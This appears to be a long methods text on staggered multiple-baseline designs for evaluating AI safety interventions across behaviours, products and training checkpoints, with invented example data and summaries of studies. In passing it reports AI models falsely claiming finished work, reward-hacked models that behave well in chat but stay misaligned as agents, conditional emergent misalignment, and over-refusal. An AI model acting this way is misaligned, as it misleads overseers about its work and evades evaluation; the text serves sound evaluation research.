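The pilot is much better suited to AI than to people, because a team with the model's weights can pilot its rules on an exact copy, while a child outside the study may learn differently from the children in it. The team would test the model with no rule and with each of the three rules alone, using 1,000 prompts for each of the four behaviours, including the control. This takes 16,000 replies and estimates every entry Mᵢⱼ with a standard error of about two points. The team could easily miss a cross-effect smaller than about four points, so it should report "no cross-effect larger than about four points" instead of "no cross-effect".

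Results from other models are a poor substitute for a pilot. Ong and colleagues found that safety-related behaviours fitted into the overall pattern of cross-effects quite differently in the Gemma and Qwen models. They also split their prompts into two sets and built a table of effects from each. The correlation between the two tables was 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model. This is good agreement for a broad survey, but individual entries could still differ, so the pilot should use the same kind of prompts as the main study.

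This pilot is itself a side-by-side test, so a team that can run it may not need to stagger anything. The pilot is most useful when the real system differs from the copy, for instance because it has live users or a memory that carries over between sessions. The team can then use the pilot's result to predict what will happen in the live system. If the first rule lowered fabricated sources by 8 points in the pilot, the team should expect a drop of that size at session 6. A drop of 20 points would suggest that something else had also changed.

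Piloting a fine-tune means running the full training on a copy of the model, so the pilot costs about as much as the intervention itself. A team short of money could pilot only the first intervention, because its cross-effects can disturb the largest number of untreated tiers.

### Choosing behaviours that don't affect each other

Choosing behaviours that look unrelated may not make them independent. Parrish, Cataldo and colleagues (1986), in *Experimental analysis of response covariation among compliant and inappropriate behaviors*, point to experiments in which researchers manipulated only one behaviour and others changed reliably, even ones that looked quite different. They studied such a link between children's compliance and their inappropriate activities.

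For steering vectors, the equivalent shortcut is to compare the vectors. A common safety check measures how similar a vector's direction is to that of the vector for refusing requests. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the vector's effect on refusal. A team that chose its tiers by this check could still see refusals change before the intervention was applied to them.

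The team therefore needs to measure how much an intervention on one behaviour changes the others. It should choose behaviours that respond to the same kind of intervention but change little when another is targeted. Fabricated sources and fabricated quotations would probably be a bad pair, since a model that becomes careful about one may well become careful about the other. Fabricated sources and disclosure of personal details look more promising, but the pilot might show otherwise.

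The team should report which behaviours it left out, just as it should report vectors it dropped for failing a trial. If it tried 20 behaviours and published only the three with the smallest cross-effects, its rules would look unusually precise.

### Choosing the order

Some strong cross-effects do little damage if they arrive after the affected behaviour has had its own turn. A team with a full set of pilot results can arrange the tiers accordingly. Suppose its pilot gave these invented effects, in percentage points:

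| Rule against | Agreement with false claims | Fabricated sources | False reports of finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false claims | −28 | −8 | 0 |
| Fabricated sources | −2 | −20 | −1 |
| False reports of finished work | −3 | −6 | −17 |

In the original order, the rule on agreement comes first and lowers fabricated sources by 8 points while they are still in baseline. Neither of the first two rules has much effect on false reports, so the cross-effects on untreated tiers total 9 points (8 + 0 + 1).

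Fabricated sources are the behaviour most affected by the other rules, so the team should treat them first. If it treats agreement second and false reports last, the rule on sources changes agreement by 2 points and false reports by 1 before either is treated, and the rule on agreement does not change false reports. These cross-effects total 3 points, the lowest of the six possible orders. The worst order is false reports, then agreement, then fabricated sources, with a total of 17.

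In the best order, agreement falls from 40% to about 38% at session 6 and false reports fall from 25% to 24%, changes the team could hardly distinguish from chance. Fabricated sources drop to 10%, and the team has five sessions to measure that result before it adds the rule on agreement. That rule may reduce fabricated sources further, though probably by less than the 8 points seen in the pilot, since far fewer failures remain. Whatever the size of that effect, the team should judge the rule on sources by sessions 6 to 10 alone.

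Ordering can't help when each of two rules strongly affects the other's target, because whichever rule is introduced first will also change the other behaviour before its turn.

Choosing the order by cross-effects also means not choosing it at random, though Ledford considers a random order reasonable when no sequence makes better sense for treatment. The team could partly randomise the order by tossing a coin between the two that begin with fabricated sources, since both have low totals (3 and 6 points). It could still draw the dates of the phase changes at random.

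### Adding tiers, withdrawing a rule or using contexts

A behaviour that the team doesn't know how to change can still make a good control tier, because nobody will treat it. Ong and colleagues likewise kept measuring the behaviours they had no working vector for, to see how other vectors affected them.

With an extra treated tier, a team that loses one tier to a cross-effect may still be able to distinguish a real change from random variation. Lanovaz and Turgeon (2020), in *How Many Tiers Do We Need?*, found that in designs with at least three tiers, requiring a clear change in only two of them kept false positives adequately under control. But that result doesn't help to distinguish a rule's effect from that of a model update, so the phase changes in the two remaining tiers need to be well separated.

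Withdrawing the intervention is the most direct remedy. Ledford illustrates this with made-up data in which a third behaviour changes as the researcher treats the first two. The researcher then withdraws the intervention and brings it back. An AI team can do the same between sessions 6 and 11, on a test copy of the current model that no customer uses. If fabricated sources return to 30% when the team removes the first rule and fall to 22% when it restores the rule, the first rule does affect fabricated sources. The copy must be of the current model, because an older one would lack any update that arrived at session 6.

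Removing a steering vector works the same way, but the team can undo a fine-tune only by reloading earlier weights, which also removes any later training. If the system is an agent with memory, the team would need to delete the notes written under the rule or start from a memory saved before session 6.

If the behaviours are too closely linked, the team can keep one behaviour and use deployment contexts as its tiers. A rule in the system prompt of a customer-service chat can't directly change a coding tool with a separate prompt. Contexts don't work as tiers for a fine-tune if both products run on the same weights, because the fine-tune would change both at once. Ledford also warns that a classroom aide who has used a reward system successfully in maths may start using it at lunch, where the researchers want an untouched baseline. Similarly, an engineer who likes the new rule could copy it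 into the next product's prompt before the planned date.

Researchers can also combine designs, for example by staggering an intervention across behaviours within each person and repeating this with several people. An AI team could do the same with two or three models from different suppliers. An update to one supplier's model wouldn't affect the others, though the same rule may affect behaviours it doesn't target differently in each model.

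### How far the change spreads

What the team can claim depends on how much of the later tiers' expected effect has already appeared. Suppose that at session 6 agreement fell to 12%, fabricated sources to 10% and false reports to 8%. The last two figures are the levels that the other two rules were expected to produce at sessions 11 and 16, so the effect has spread fully to the later tiers. Adding those rules on schedule would show very little, because few failures remain for them to prevent.

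The staggered data alone show only that something at session 6 improved all three behaviours, which is no more than a before-and-after comparison would show. If a control tier stayed flat, the first rule would be a more likely cause, provided that a model update would have changed that tier too. If the team then removed the rule from a copy and all three rates rose again, it could be fairly confident that the rule reduced all three failures. It still couldn't conclude that the template for writing rules works in general, because it would have tested only one rule.

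The altered example, in which fabricated sources fell from 30% to 22%, shows partial spread, which weakens the conclusions less than complete spread would. If the rate holds at 22% and then drops to 10% when the team introduces the second rule, the second tier still has a clear change at its own phase change. The team can claim that each rule reduced its own target when introduced, but it should credit the second rule with 12 points, not 20. It needs one of the tests above to explain the earlier 8-point fall.

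That claim depends on the rate being steady before session 11. If fabricated sources fell from 28% in session 6 to 20% in session 10, they might have reached 10% a few sessions later without the second rule. Ledford advises researchers not to change conditions in any tier until the data are stable again after a possible outside event. The team should therefore postpone the second rule until the rate is steady, even if that disrupts the schedule.

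Sometimes the untreated behaviour gets worse. The first rule, which tells the assistant to correct false claims instead of agreeing with them, might lead it to invent sources to back up its corrections. Fabricated sources might then rise, for example, from 30% to 36% at session 6. Ledford describes a similar risk with children, where stopping one behaviour may increase another if a programme suppresses spitting, hitting and throwing one after another without offering a better way to get the same rewards.

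If the two behaviours change in opposite directions, an event with the same effect on both can't be the explanation, but an update that affects them differently could be. For example, an update that made the model more assertive might lead it to disagree with users more often and also cite more sources that don't exist. The staggered data alone therefore show at most that agreement with users fell and fabricated sources rose together, and that an event with the same effect on both can't explain this. A withdrawal test could show whether the rule caused both changes.

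The rise also affects how the team should report the second rule's effect. If fabricated sources then fell from 36% to 10%, the rule would seem to have removed 26 percentage points. But six of those points may only have reversed the increase from the first rule, and the rate would be 20 points lower than with the original assistant. A team that reported reductions of 28 points for the first rule and 26 for the second, without mentioning the rise, would exaggerate their combined benefit.

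### When spread is the aim

When an intervention's effect spreads to other behaviours, it is a nuisance in this design, but a safety team would often welcome it because nobody can write a rule or a training example for every way a model might mislead people. If a rule against agreeing with false claims also made the model stop inventing sources and misreporting its work, that would be better than having three separate rules.

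A multiple-baseline design across behaviours is the wrong way to test whether a rule aimed at one behaviour also improves others, because the better the rule generalises, the weaker the evidence becomes. A team should instead run a side-by-side test of the first rule alone, listing in advance the untargeted behaviours it hopes will improve and measuring all of them with and without the rule. It should also allow for the number of comparisons. With ten independent behaviours and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

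Ledford describes a 2008 study that kept the two purposes apart. Ledford, Gast, Luscre and Ayres taught six boys with autism, in pairs, to read words found on signs and products, such as "caution". The sets of words were the tiers, and each boy's score on a set stayed at zero until lessons on it began. The researchers also tested each boy on the words they were teaching his partner, and all six had learned at least some of them. Because those words were measured separately, the extra learning counted as a finding and didn't spoil any baseline.

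An AI team that can't run the model with and without the rule over the same period can still make the same separation by adding the rule to three products at different times and measuring the whole set of behaviours in each. If the rule generalises, the untargeted behaviours should improve in each product when the rule is added there. The set should again include behaviours that might get worse, such as refusing harmless requests.

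## Staggering an intervention across deployment contexts

A team can add the same rule, word for word, to three products at different times, whereas staggering an intervention across behaviours requires a different rule for each tier. If the targeted behaviour drops in each product when the rule is added, that is evidence that this particular rule works, at least in products like these. But products differ in many ways at once, and a safety measure that works in one may do much less in another.

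### What separates one context from another

Contexts can differ in product, system prompt, tools, language or user group. The English and Japanese versions of a chat assistant may differ only in language, so if a rule fails in one of them, the team knows to look for a reason related to language. A chat assistant and a coding agent differ in almost everything, which makes a failure in one harder to explain, but success in both is better evidence that the rule works widely.

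*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) lists four differences between an agent and a model that only answers questions. The agent receives richer inputs, can take many more actions, gets feedback over many steps, and runs inside software that helps it plan and remember. The paper cites experiments in which models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. Two products that share a model may therefore behave very differently.

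The measured behaviour should have the same definition in every context, though the evidence for it will vary. One example is falsely reporting that work is finished. A chat assistant might claim to have checked every row of a table after reading half of it. A coding agent might report that its tests passed when it never ran them, and a customer-support agent might announce a refund that does not appear in the payment system. The judge needs the agents' tool logs to catch the coding and customer-support cases.

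### Switching the intervention on in one place

A prompt rule is easy to limit to one deployment context. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), a research agent called Ark sends its system prompt to the model with every request, so a new line takes effect at the next request. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that assembles its system prompt from sections, each included only when its condition is met. A team with similar software could put the rule in a section that loads in only one product. OpenDev also uses a much shorter prompt for its thinking phase, so the team would need to check that the rule is present at every step where it matters.

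The same line added to several products' system prompts sits among different text in each one. *Arbiter* (2026) counted 245 lines in the system prompt of Google's Gemini CLI, 298 in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 1,490 in Anthropic's Claude Code, all of which are coding agents. Rules in a prompt compete with each other, so a line that works in the shortest prompt could have less effect in the longest. *Mind the GAP* (2026) used a sensible format for comparing safety instructions across different kinds of work, keeping each kind's own system prompt and adding the same text at the end.

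A team that runs the model itself can also limit a steering vector to one context by adding it only to requests from that product. On a hosted model, the supplier would have to offer this option.

To stagger a fine-tune across products that share weights, the team can train one new copy, keep the old copy running, and route each product's requests to the new copy when its turn comes. However, moving a product to different servers could itself change its behaviour, so it would be safer to give every product its own copy of the original weights from session 1 and replace only the weights at the phase change.

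### What the contexts still share

Separate products often have a lot in common behind the scenes, and this determines how far an outside event reaches.

| What changes | Example | Contexts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier updates the model | All that use this model |
| Serving software | A faulty setting on some servers | Those whose requests reach these servers |
| Judge | A new version scores more leniently | All that it scores |
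| Users | A news story brings in many newcomers | Those that the newcomers use |
| Stored memory | An agent saves misleading notes | All that read these notes |
| The product's own prompt, tools or code | Engineers release a new version | Usually one |

Events in the last row are the greatest threat to the across-tier comparison. Anthropic traced the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three changes that affected this tool and two related products but not the API, through which other developers use its models. One was a bug, present from March 26 to April 10, that discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. This made the model forgetful and repetitive.

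If a team had added a rule to Claude Code on March 26, with a product built on the API as its untreated tier, it might have blamed the rule for forgetfulness caused by a bug. Claude Code would have become more forgetful while the API product didn't change. Subtracting the change in the API product wouldn't have helped, because the bug never reached it.

To detect other changes in a product, the team can also measure behaviours there that the rule shouldn't affect. For a coding agent, the team could track how often the agent repeats a search. A sudden rise would suggest that something other than the rule had changed in the product.

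Repeating the intervention in other products doesn't isolate its effect if the team always releases it alongside another change. Anthropic's instruction limiting the length of Claude Code's replies shipped on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. If a team adds its safety rule to each product as part of a major release, something else in the release could explain the change in behaviour in every tier. The team should therefore release the rule on its own, several sessions before or after any other planned change.

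### One rule in three products

In another invented example, a team adds the same rule against falsely reporting work as finished to a chat assistant at session 6, a coding agent at session 11 and a customer-support agent at session 16. The team runs 200 test tasks on each product in every session. Between sessions 12 and 13, the supplier updates the model that all three products use.

| Product | Rule added at | Sessions 1–5 | Sessions 6–10 | Sessions 11–12 | Sessions 13–15 | Sessions 16–20 |
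|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | Session 6 | 20% | 7% | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Coding agent | Session 11 | 30% | 30% | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Support agent | Session 16 | 24% | 24% | 24% | 17% | 6% |

The update can't explain the drops in the chat assistant and the coding agent, because both drops came before it. Each drop also occurred while results for the other two products stayed flat.

At session 13, the support agent's rate falls from 24% to 17% without the rule. The standard error of this difference is about two points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The other two products improve in the same session, and remaining failures fall by roughly 30% in all three, as one might expect from a better model.

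The team should judge the rule in the support agent against the 17% failure rate measured after the update. Measured this way, the rule removes 11 points, or 65% of the failures, close to the 65% and 67% it removed in the other products. Using the average of all 15 baseline sessions, 22.6%, would overstate the rule's effect at almost 17 points. The team would also overstate the effect if it used the coding agent as a control and subtracted that agent's three-point fall from 24%. The resulting expected rate of 21% is too high because the coding agent had fewer failures left for the update to remove.

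The result would have been much harder to interpret if the update had arrived at session 16. The support agent's failure rate would have dropped from 24% to 6% in one step, and the only signs of the update would have been drops of two and three points in the other products, each about two standard errors. An improved model is hard to detect in products that already have the rule because they have few failures left to eliminate. It would be easier to detect in a fourth product that never gets the rule. If the supplier announces the update in advance, the team can also postpone its third phase change.

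### How differently contexts can respond

The near-identical 65% reductions in the example are optimistic. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compared AI agents with and without a safety warning in their prompts. The warning reduced unsafe actions for most models and types of risk, but by uneven amounts. Claude models improved little because they took few unsafe actions to begin with, and a rare behaviour makes a poor tier for the same reason.

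A safety instruction may even have opposite effects in different languages. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten people living in a facility where an authority figure became more coercive over 15 turns. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, played all ten. Some or all of them received a safety instruction of about 200 tokens (word fragments), which told them to refuse harmful demands and treat everyone with respect. Fukui scored each run by counting keywords and other markers in what the characters said:

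Pathology index = z(private monologue) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Each z is how many standard deviations a run's value is above or below a reference average. In a first study, Fukui compared groups in which everyone had the instruction with groups in which nobody did, using 15 runs of each per language. The instruction lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.24) but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese (0.06 to 1.92).

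The second study covered 16 languages in 1,174 runs, with the instruction given to 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the group. The index was lower at 100% than at 0% in eight languages and higher in the other eight. Fukui reports a complete separation between the two sets of languages, but this was inevitable because the languages were sorted by the sign of the change. Many of the changes were also small. If runs varied about as much as in the first study, the standard error of each change would be around 0.6 points, and ten of the 16 changes were less than twice that.

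A later test, which Fukui registered before collecting the runs at 30%, 50% and 70%, found that the instruction's effect differed between the two sets. In one set, the index fell reliably as more characters received the instruction, but it showed no clear trend in the other. If this test included the original runs, it was partly circular too. The evidence that the instruction fails to help in some languages is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The difference between the sets also came almost entirely from private monologue, which is not obviously a safety failure.

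The instruction was in English in every language condition, and Fukui accepts that this mismatch might explain the Japanese result. The Japanese increase also did not recur when Fukui tried two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, with ten runs per condition. All of these comparisons were between separate runs, with no phase changes. A team that wants to use languages as tiers would need to decide beforehand whether to translate the rule. A translation may change its meaning slightly, but an English rule in a Japanese product adds a mismatch that the English product doesn't have.

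A model can also behave differently in chat and in agentic work. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* reports that they gave a misaligned model standard training from human feedback. The model then behaved well in chat evaluations but remained misaligned on agentic tasks.

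In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced a similar gap on a small scale. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, as in the original emergent misalignment experiment, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest chat. Misaligned answers to eight ordinary questions almost disappeared. When a system prompt asked for the answers in a Python template, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, though still only 0.41% of the total.

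The gap was much larger when a single round of training mixed the two kinds of data. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt and less than 0.4% of the time without it. Testing this model only with ordinary chat questions would have revealed almost no misalignment.

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) suggests that this failure is partly inherent to safety. In its experiments, models learned to imitate safe and unsafe teachers about equally easily on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour carried over to new tasks much less well than the unsafe behaviour.

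The choice of tiers limits what a team can conclude. If the team staggers a safety fine-tune across three chat products and each improves when it receives the fine-tune, the team has good evidence about chat but very little about a coding agent. To learn about the coding agent, the team has to include it as a tier and test it with its real prompt and tools.

### Training that spreads from one persona to others

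An unwanted habit can spread easily between deployment contexts, even though safety training can fail to carry over. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless example. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", which had its own system prompt. A reward that OpenAI used to train this personality happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, such mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

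In a multiple-baseline design with personalities as tiers, this would have disturbed the untreated baselines at the first phase change. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the post doesn't mention a comparison run without the reward, which would have tested it more directly.

Some personalities would have made misleading controls. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, but fell under Efficient and Professional. The two models no doubt differed in other ways, so these figures don't measure only the habit's spread. Still, a team that had used only Professional as its untreated tier would have seen no sign that the habit was spreading.

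The episode also shows why a team should plot each context separately. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. If OpenAI retired Nerdy and its users moved to the other personalities, the overall rate of goblin mentions would fall by about two-thirds even if no other personality changed.

A prompt rule doesn't change a model's weights, but its effects can still reach other contexts. Agents in two products may share stored notes, and a supplier may train its next model on conversations that took place under the rule. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it produced such mentions even more often than GPT-5.4 did.

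### When two contexts change and one does not

Suppose the support agent's rate had stayed at 17% after session 16, while the chat assistant and coding agent improved as before. The rule may not work in customer support, it may never have reached the support agent, or the other two improvements may have been coincidences.

Delivery is the easiest of these to check. The team should save the full text of the requests from every product and search it for the rule. The rule may be missing because the software loads it only under certain conditions, or because the agent hands part of the work to a second agent with its own prompt. Users can also remove rules. For example, when OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions to suppress mentions of goblins, it also published a command that starts Codex without that line.

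Partial delivery produces a smaller drop. If a share p of requests contains the rule, the measured rate will be

p × (rate with the rule) + (1 − p) × (rate without it)

If the rate is 6% under one condition and 17% under the other, delivering the intervention to half of the requests gives an overall rate of 11.5%. A weaker effect on every request could produce the same figure, so researchers can tell the two apart only by checking the saved requests.

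Checking for the expected behaviour is a poor substitute for inspecting the requests sent to the model. Fukui checked whether the safety instruction increased protective speech by at least 20%. It did with Llama, but not with either of the other two models in either language. Yet GPT-4o-mini's pathology index fell clearly in English, so the instruction may have worked in a way Fukui didn't expect. This kind of check can't distinguish that from an instruction that had no effect.

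If every saved request contains the rule, the most likely explanation is that the rule has a limited effect. A side-by-side test on a copy of the support agent would check this, and the failures themselves may show the reason. For example, the payment software might reply "accepted" when it has only queued a refund. The agent would then unknowingly pass on a false report, and no rule about honesty would help. The team can still claim that the rule works in the other two products. For the support agent, it should report that the data make a reduction of more than about four points unlikely, though chance could hide a smaller one.

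A coincidence in both of the other products is less likely, but more plausible than one in all three. Under the assumptions that gave a 1 in 8,000 chance of three matches with the schedule, the chance of at least two is about 1 in 138.

The team can find out whether the rule is keeping failure rates low by removing it from current copies of the chat assistant and the coding agent. If it is, the rates should rise to about 14% and 21%, rather than the original 20% and 30%, because the update removed about 30% of failures. If they stay at 5% and 7%, something other than the rule is keeping them low.

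## Staggering an intervention across training checkpoints

A team that trains its own model can also use points in training as tiers, in two ways that need different tests. It can change the training itself, for example by adding safety data, and start that change at several points. Or it can apply a finished intervention, such as a steering vector, to one saved checkpoint after another.

### A finished intervention on saved checkpoints

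For a finished intervention, a side-by-side test is usually stronger than staggering. A saved checkpoint doesn't change, so the team can run the same prompts on it with and without the vector, and ten checkpoints give ten separate estimates of the vector's effect. If the team used the vector only on the last five checkpoints, it would test each checkpoint in only one condition, and anything the model learned between the fifth and sixth checkpoints could explain a change.

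One exception is a vector that stays on during training. The model learns with the vector in place, so switching it off later doesn't restore the model that would have existed without it. The team therefore needs a branch.

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares steered and unsteered outputs at successive checkpoints of the language model CrystalCoder. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Well before that point, the model could already express anger when prompted. On four sets of reasoning questions, steering towards factual and commonsense knowledge lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at late ones.

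If a team using a staggered design had switched on the anger vector halfway through training, it would have seen no immediate change and then a jump some time later. The team couldn't have told whether the vector had started to work or the model had become angrier by itself.

She and colleagues derived a new vector at each checkpoint, so they kept the method constant but not the intervention. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested both a constant method and a constant vector. They used 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At each checkpoint they derived vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Vectors tested on the checkpoint they came from began to work within the first 0.22%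 of pretraining, though the humour vector barely worked even at the end.

They then applied the unchanged vectors to later versions of the model. Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant, but those from later checkpoints generally steered it more strongly. The same vector's effect also varied between successive versions, and it weakened most when the developers trained the model on preferences between answers. In a second model, Apertus-8B, vectors for evil taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

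A team that wants to know whether a particular vector will keep working therefore needs to reuse that vector at later checkpoints. Deriving a new vector at each checkpoint instead tests whether the derivation method works throughout training.

The strength of the vector also needs care, because the typical size of a model's activations changes substantially during pretraining. Moskvoretskii et al. scaled their vectors to the typical activation size in the model they were steering. She et al. used one fixed multiplier throughout, which may be part of the reason steering appeared so much later in their study, although the models, traits and recipes also differed.

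### How a branch gets its baseline

Safety data can't be switched off in a model that has already learned from it, so a team has to plan the comparison before training goes ahead. Suppose a lab is training a model on 600 billion tokens of web text and wants to know whether safety data would reduce the share of harmful requests that the model carries out. It could proceed as follows:

1. Train the model from start to finish without the safety data, saving checkpoints along the way.
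2. Choose three checkpoints as starting points, for example those after 150, 300 and 450 billion tokens.
3. Start a branch from each one. The branch gets the same text in the same order as the original run, except that safety data replaces a fixed share of it.
4. Measure each branch and the original run at the same token counts.

Up to 150 billion tokens, the first branch and the original run are the same model, so the original run's measurements are the branch's baseline. After that, the original run shows what would have happened without the safety data. At 200 billion tokens, both models have had the same amount of training on nearly the same text. If the original run has come to carry out harmful requests more often, or has become better at recognising tests, the lab can see how much of the branch's change would have happened anyway.

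The original run never receives the safety data, so it is also a control tier for every branch, including the last.

The measurements are concurrent in tokens, but not necessarily in calendar time. If the lab runs its branches a month after the original run, it may be using newer software or different hardware. Restarting from a checkpoint can also disturb training, particularly if the lab saved only the weights and not the optimiser state (the running averages that help determine the size of each update). To check for both problems, the lab can start one more branch with no change to the data. If that branch diverges from the original run, something other than the safety data is affecting the results.

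The lab needs three branches to find out whether the effect recurs at other stages of training. A single branch is enough to rule out an outside event as the cause, because comparing it with the original run is already a side-by-side test.

### Swapped pronouns and labelled text

In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released 16 language models with 154 checkpoints each, all trained on public data in a known order. They used these models to test how the wording of training data affects gender bias. For four model sizes, they went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens (7% of training) before the end. They restored the optimiser state and repeated the rest of training on the same data, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They kept the data in the same order because earlier research suggested that order alone might affect bias.

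All four retrained models matched occupations with stereotyped pronouns less often than the originals did. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Because only the pronouns differed, this is good evidence that the pronouns caused the change.

The experiment by Biderman and colleagues provides less evidence about timing. They tried a second starting point with only one model, which had 1.4 billion parameters, and began the change 63 billion tokens before the end of training. This version of the model also saw three times as much altered text, so any difference between the two versions could come from the amount of text instead of the starting point.

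In the most successful method in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an automatic scorer labelled each sentence or line of the training text as good or bad, and the researchers later asked the model for good text. Using a smaller model of 124 million parameters, they compared introducing the labels at the beginning of training, halfway through, and after 90% of it.

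One of their tests counted items of personal information, such as email addresses, per character of the model's output. The scores were 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels on the second half, and 0.0023 with labels on roughly the last tenth. (Korbak and colleagues print 3.3 billion tokens beside the last figure, apparently a slip for about 330 million.)

They also plotted the scores over the course of training, next to those of a run without labels, which is close to what a multiple-baseline study requires. However, when they introduced the labels late, they also reset the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The labels and the learning rate therefore changed at the same time. A later start also meant less labelled text, and they concluded that a model's alignment depends closely on how much feedback it receives.

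### Safety data after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of training

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares 1.7-billion-parameter models pretrained on 600 billion tokens each. One model received safety data from the start. Two others began on text without harmful content and received safety data later, one after 20% of training and the other after 60%. A fourth, labelled 100%, trained only on text without harmful content.

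The safety data came from an earlier project by Maini and colleagues and took three forms:

- Rewritten versions of harmful passages, which kept the useful information but explained why the behaviour was dangerous.
- Conversations in which an assistant refused a harmful request and gave its reasons.
- Harmful text with a special marker scattered through it at random, so that the model would learn to associate the marker with harm.

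Sam and colleagues also trained models without the marker. For models trained with it, they could use two decoding methods, or ways of choosing the words of a reply. Standard decoding picks each token at random from the ten most likely. SafeBeam develops ten candidate replies in parallel and drops the half that seem most likely to produce the harm marker next.

They tested the models straight after pretraining by giving them the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and here included some refusals, they tested the models again on four standard sets of harmful requests. They tested a third time after one pass of fine-tuning on school maths problems, because even unrelated training can weaken a model's refusals. Finally, they searched for strings of characters that would make each model comply when added to a harmful request.

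| Test | Safest start with standard decoding | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on maths | About 20% | 0% |
| Against attack strings | No noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |

With standard decoding, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining. This supports earlier findings that a model with no knowledge of harmful material may be more likely to comply with harmful requests.

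The advantage of an early start under SafeBeam makes sense because the method depends on the model predicting the marker in the right places. Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations and found that an early start made harmful text easier to distinguish from safe text, especially with the marker. They suggest that a later start helps under standard decoding because the model first learns language and general knowledge, but they didn't test that explanation.

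They found that starting early did little harm. Average accuracy on seven tests of general ability was 37.2% for the 0% start, 36.7% for the 20% start, 35.6% for the 60% start and 36.1% for the 100% start. With standard decoding, models with early starts also refused slightly fewer harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused a few more of these requests, but a larger share of their answers were helpful.

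### Why this is not a multiple-baseline study

Only two of the four models have a phase change, one at 120 billion tokens and the other at 360 billion, and the usual minimum is three. The other two models don't have one because the 0% model has no baseline and the 100% model never gets the intervention.

The baseline is also a safety measure, because removing harmful text is one of the main ways developers try to make pretraining safer. Introducing the safety data replaces that measure with another and exposes the model to harmful subjects for the first time. The study therefore can't show what the safety data would add to training on ordinary web text.

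A bigger problem is that the starting point determines how much training includes the safety data. If s is the share of training completed at the start, then

training with safety data = 600 × (1 − s) billion tokens

This gives 600, 480, 240 and 0 billion tokens for the four models. The starting point determines the amount, so the results cannot separate the effects of the two on safety.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and reply that the models with the most safety data weren't consistently the safest. That rules out more always being better, but a moderate amount could still be best, just as a moderate delay could be. If 480 billion tokens with safety data worked better than either 600 or 240 billion, the 20% model would do best even if timing had no effect.

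Sam and colleagues also took no measurements during pretraining. They tested only finished models, before and after fine-tuning, so nobody can check whether the rate of harmful completions was steady before 120 billion tokens or whether it fell soon afterwards. The error bands on their graphs don't help, since they seem to reflect repeated sampling of replies and repeated training of the classifiers, not repeated pretraining.

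Comparing finished models is still a reasonable way to find out when to start in order to get the safest one, because a developer with a fixed budget has to accept that a later start leaves room for less safety data. But the comparison can't show that timing caused the differences.

### The same data at a later start

To separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount, a lab has to give every branch the same amount of safety data. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, did so with a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. They trained six branches from its 49-billion-token checkpoint for 500 million tokens each, on different kinds of text. All six then went through the same instruction tuning and the same training on preferences between answers. The preference training was meant to make the models more helpful, but it also made them refuse fewer harmful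 requests.

After instruction tuning, the branch trained on safety text was no more likely to refuse than the one trained on web text. The preference training then lowered the web branch's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety branch's by 24.0. A lab that stopped measuring after instruction tuning would have concluded that the safety text had no effect on refusals. However, the safety branch also refused harmless requests more often than the web branch did.

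Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison from later checkpoints, again with 500 million tokens. The safety branch's advantage was 9.1 points at the first checkpoint (on a slightly different set of prompts), 3.0 points at 504 billion tokens, and about 0.5 points at 4 trillion. The 3.0-point estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three repeats.

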